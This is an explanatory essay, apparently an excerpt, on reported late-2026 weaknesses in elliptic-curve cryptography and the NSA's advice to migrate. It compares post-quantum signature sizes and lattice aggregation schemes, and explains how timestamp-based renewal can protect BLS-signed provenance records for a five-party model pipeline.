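On 2 December 2026, the NSA advised the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists practical steps that include inventorying public-key algorithms and deciding what to do about equipment that can't be updated. In a separate statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director found that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

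On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws are mathematical but leave NIST's post-quantum standards untouched, and neither company sees an immediate threat to the public. Even so, both now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The statement does not name any algorithm or give details of the methods.

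The NSA advises operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists, and its examples include "pairing-based cryptography" and every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that an algorithm's absence from the lists doesn't make it insecure, because the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind. But Garrett also finds it odd that the examples omit short RSA keys, which aren't on the approved lists either. Chrome is about to stop trusting intermediate certificates that use P-256, the common 256-bit curve, but will keep trusting those that use 2048-bit RSA keys.

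In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the same passage that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. On this reading, the NSA mentions pairings because most pairing curves, including BLS12-381, have groups of about that size. The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed, and it rests on an incomplete list.

Later press reports are consistent with this. TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* summarises a *New York Times* report of 7 December, in which unnamed sources describe a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography that Anthropic found in October and OpenAI largely reproduced in November. The companies responded only by referring to their joint statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) notes that the affected algorithm and the scope of the weakness are still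 unknown.

The most specific claim is a rumour, reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), that a new algorithm reduces the security of an *N*-bit curve key from *N*/2 to *N*/3 bits. A 256-bit curve would then offer 85 bits of security instead of 128. Cook's rough estimates of the cost of breaking one key range from $10 million to $1 billion. If the rumour is true and the attack works on pairing curves, BLS12-381 would also fall to 85 bits.

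No public evidence supports either condition. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) discusses BLS signatures and pairings and concludes that nobody outside knows how far the weakness extends. Nobody has shown that pairing groups are affected, but no public evidence rules it out.

An attack that takes a lot of computation would threaten some schemes more than others. With BLS, a forger has to find the secret key of each party it wants to impersonate. The 2020 scheme of Chatterjee and Kabaleeshwaran is a more attractive target, because computing two discrete logarithms reveals the setup secrets *s* and *t*, which let a forger change the message under any first signer's signature. If a hundred companies shared one setup, the work of finding two keys would be enough to attack all of them.

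Ordinary signatures on P-256, Sigstore's default, would be no safer than BLS if 256-bit curves have weakened. For systems that can't yet use post-quantum signatures, the NSA accepts P-384 or 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Five P-384 signatures take 480 bytes and five RSA signatures 1,920. With RSA, signers could also use the sequential scheme of 2004, which takes about 384 bytes and lets verifiers check the signing order, but quantum computers would eventually break that scheme too.

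### Post-quantum signatures for five parties

NIST has standardised two general-purpose post-quantum signatures. ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. NIST has also selected Falcon, a lattice scheme that has shorter signatures but is harder to implement safely. The table compares them with the classical signatures at the sizes used earlier.

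| Scheme | One signature | One public key | Five signatures | Five signatures with keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS aggregate | 48 bytes for all five | 96 bytes | 48 bytes | 528 bytes |
| Ordinary 256-bit curve | 64 bytes | 33 bytes | 320 bytes | 485 bytes |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 897 bytes | 3,330 bytes | 7,815 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes | 16,545 bytes | 26,305 bytes |
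| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | 39,280 bytes | 39,440 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 16,224 bytes | 48 bytes | 81,120 bytes | 81,360 bytes |

Falcon-512 and SLH-DSA-128s are designed for a lower security level than the other two post-quantum options, ML-DSA-65 and SLH-DSA-192s. Those two are the fairest pair to compare, and signatures from SLH-DSA-192s, which is hash-based, are about five times as long as those from ML-DSA-65.

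The five ML-DSA signatures are 345 times the size of the BLS aggregate, but the difference hardly matters next to the size of a large model's weights. The signatures and keys download in about a fifth of a millisecond on a one-gigabit connection, and even with SLH-DSA-192s they take less than a millisecond.

SLH-DSA suits provenance because it adds almost no new assumptions. The record already depends on a hash function to link the statements and identify the files, and if that function fails, no signature scheme can protect the record. SLH-DSA signs slowly, but a pipeline makes only a few signatures per release. Campbell recommends it for long-lived archives but notes that the NSA's rules for national security systems don't include it.

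A party can sign each statement with both an old and a new scheme, which Campbell calls a hybrid mode. If the verifier requires both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes. The five parties could keep their BLS aggregate as the old signature for only 48 extra bytes. However, a user whose software checks only the BLS aggregate gets no protection from the new scheme.

### Aggregating post-quantum signatures

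Lattice signatures don't combine as easily as BLS signatures. A 3,309-byte ML-DSA-65 signature contains a 3,200-byte response, a 48-byte challenge and a 61-byte hint that corrects rounding. The verifier uses the response and the challenge to reconstruct a random commitment the signer made at the start.

An aggregator can roughly halve the total size of a set of Schnorr signatures by combining the responses and keeping each commitment. In *Overfull*, Boudgoust and Roux-Langlois tried the same approach with lattice signatures, which have a similar structure, but their aggregates were larger than the separate signatures. A lattice signature is secure only if its response is short, and sums of responses are longer, so the scheme needs larger parameters. The verifier also can't reconstruct the individual commitments from a combined response, so the aggregate must include them, and they are large.

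In *Sequential Half-Aggregation of Lattice-Based Signatures* (2023), Boudgoust and Takahashi combine the commitments and keep every response. The verifier works backwards from the last signer, as in the 2004 RSA scheme, so this design does check the order. But the responses make up nearly all of the signature, so removing everything else from an ML-DSA-65 signature would save at most 109 bytes per signer, about 3%. Boudgoust and Takahashi concluded that no lattice-based sequential scheme yet compressed well. They also showed that an earlier scheme built on Falcon was insecure, and repaired it.

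Hash-and-sign schemes do somewhat better. The signer hashes the message to a target value and uses a secret to find an input that a public function maps to that target. With RSA, inputs and targets have the same size, so each signer can fold the whole previous signature into the next target. In most post-quantum schemes, inputs are longer than targets, so Meneghetti and Signorini's *History-Free Sequential Aggregation of Hash-and-Sign Signatures* (2024) folds in as much of the previous signature as fits and attaches the remainder. The verifier again removes the layers in reverse, so the order matters.

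The saving per signer is therefore limited to the length of a target. UOV, a scheme submitted to NIST, has a version with 128-byte signatures and 44-byte targets, so each additional signer saves at most 44 bytes, about a third of a signature. Five signatures would take roughly 464 bytes plus a small overhead, instead of 640. But each public key takes about 44 kilobytes even when compressed, so users who don't already have the keys would need to download far more data than aggregation saves.

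A different approach replaces the signatures with a short proof that valid signatures exist. *Aggregating Falcon Signatures with LaBRADOR* (Aardal, Aranha and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with a lattice-based proof system. Anyone holding the signatures can produce the proof without the signers' cooperation. A proof covering thousands of signatures takes on the order of 100 kilobytes, whereas 10,000 Falcon-512 signatures take 6.7 megabytes. For five signatures, the proof would be many times larger than the 3,330 bytes it replaces. The proof also doesn't show who signed first, because a valid proof can be made from the same signatures listed in any order.

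Other schemes combine signatures on a common message. *Chipmunk* (Fleischhacker, Herold and colleagues, 2023) uses lattices to compress 8,192 signatures into about 136 kilobytes, or 17 bytes per signer. *Hash-Based Multi-Signatures for Post-Quantum Ethereum* (Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2025) develops hash-based signatures designed to be compressed with a proof. Neither checks the order of signing, and both are designed for everyone to sign during the same numbered time slot, which suits a blockchain but not a pipeline whose parties sign months apart.

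| Approach | Messages | Compression | Checks order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, ML-DSA type | Different | About 3% at most | Yes |
| Sequential, hash-and-sign | Different | About a third with UOV | Yes |
| Proof of Falcon signatures | Different | Around 100 kilobytes for thousands of signers; no saving for five | No |
| Chipmunk | Same, in one time slot | 136 kilobytes for 8,192 signers | No |
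| Hash-based signatures with a proof | Same, in one time slot | Depends on the proof system; no saving for five | No |

None of this is worth the complexity for the five parties. They can sign linked statements with separate ML-DSA or SLH-DSA signatures and get the order from the links. Aggregation is more useful when 10,000 contributors sign, since their ML-DSA-65 signatures would take 33 megabytes, but it would still leave 20 megabytes of public keys.

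### Do the new lattice attacks matter?

Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography in the same week as the NSA's advice, and many readers confused the two. The papers describe an attack that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. According to Otto, Anthropic doesn't consider the attack a practical break, but has become somewhat less confident in both standards over the long run. Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Spiegel, notes that the attack requires a quantum computer.

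The joint statement of 5 December stresses that the weaknesses it describes are unrelated to these papers. Anthropic can therefore have doubts about ML-DSA's security in the distant future and still recommend it as the replacement for cryptography that may fail sooner.

The lattice results apply most directly to ML-DSA and to aggregation schemes that use similar problems, such as Boudgoust and Takahashi's. Falcon depends on a related but different lattice problem, so a result on ML-DSA doesn't necessarily apply to it. SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices, so as a precaution, a pipeline could sign stage statements with ML-DSA and have the Publisher add one SLH-DSA signature over the whole record.

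Newer schemes deserve more caution than the standards. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years as a NIST candidate. In July 2026, an Anthropic model working mostly alone for about 60 hours found a hidden symmetry that roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. The work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version fell from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. Post-quantum aggregation schemes have received much less scrutiny than HAWK did.

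### Renewing a record before a break

A chain that the parties signed with BLS in 2026 doesn't have to become worthless when BLS does. Somebody can protect it by showing that the complete record existed while forgery was still infeasible. The IETF standardised a format for such evidence in 2007, the Evidence Record Syntax. For the five-party chain, renewal could work like this:

1. An archivist collects the five statements, the five public keys, the aggregate and the registry's evidence about who owned each key and whether anyone had withdrawn it.
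2. The archivist verifies the chain and computes a single digest of everything collected.
3. A timestamping service signs the digest and the current date with a post-quantum key.
4. A later user verifies the timestamp, checks that its date is earlier than the break, and then verifies the old aggregate in the usual way.

A forger in 2036 could still produce a valid BLS aggregate over a false history, but not a 2027 timestamp for it. The user has to trust the timestamping service not to backdate, so several independent services are better than one. The five parties could also countersign the record with new post-quantum keys. This would be stronger evidence because they would repeat their claims, but some may have closed down by then, and a party with something to hide may refuse.

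The timestamp must cover the statements and keys as well as the aggregate. If the archivist timestamped only the 48-byte aggregate, someone able to compute discrete logarithms could construct new statements and keys that verify against it. In the earlier toy example with 11 group elements, the Curator's secret key was 3, and the aggregate with the Trainer was *g*₁^7. The forger writes a false statement for the Curator that hashes to *g*₁^8, which contributes 3·8 = 24, or 2 after wrapping around, leaving 5 to reach 7. The forger then writes another statement, which hashes to *g*₁^6, and solves 6*x* = 5 to get *x* = 10. With *g*₂^10 as the second public key, the old aggregate verifies for two statements that didn't exist when the archivist timestamped it.

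One timestamp can protect a million chains if the archivist puts their digests in a hash tree and has the service sign only the root. Each chain then needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes, plus a copy of the shared signature. A transparency log can renew all its existing entries by signing its current root with a post-quantum key. If it keeps signing only with an elliptic-curve key, a break in elliptic-curve cryptography would cast doubt on both the signatures and the log's old proofs of their dates.

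An aggregate has to be renewed as a whole because nobody can check part of it. If the archive has lost the Tuner's statement, or the Tuner refuses to disclose even its digest, the verification equation lacks one factor and the other four statements can't be verified either. With five separate signatures, the archivist could renew the remaining four, and the Curator could preserve its own statement without asking anyone else. Renewal adds a post-quantum signature over the old record, because nobody can convert a BLS aggregate into a post-quantum one. With SLH-DSA-128s, the new signature is about 160 times the size of the aggregate.

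Deciding when to renew a record is harder than renewing it. A 2027 timestamp helps only if nobody could forge BLS signatures before 2027, and the first people to gain that ability may keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have declined to publish exact dates for their discoveries, and Cook mentions speculation that the NSA knew of the rumoured attack for a decade. An archivist who waits for a public announcement may therefore be too late, whereas renewing a record early takes only a few kilobytes.

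Post-quantum timestamps also need renewal. If only the timestamp's signature scheme weakens, a new service can sign the old timestamp together with the record's digest. If the hash function weakens, the archivist must compute new digests from the original files, so someone has to keep the datasets and weights as well as the statements that describe them.
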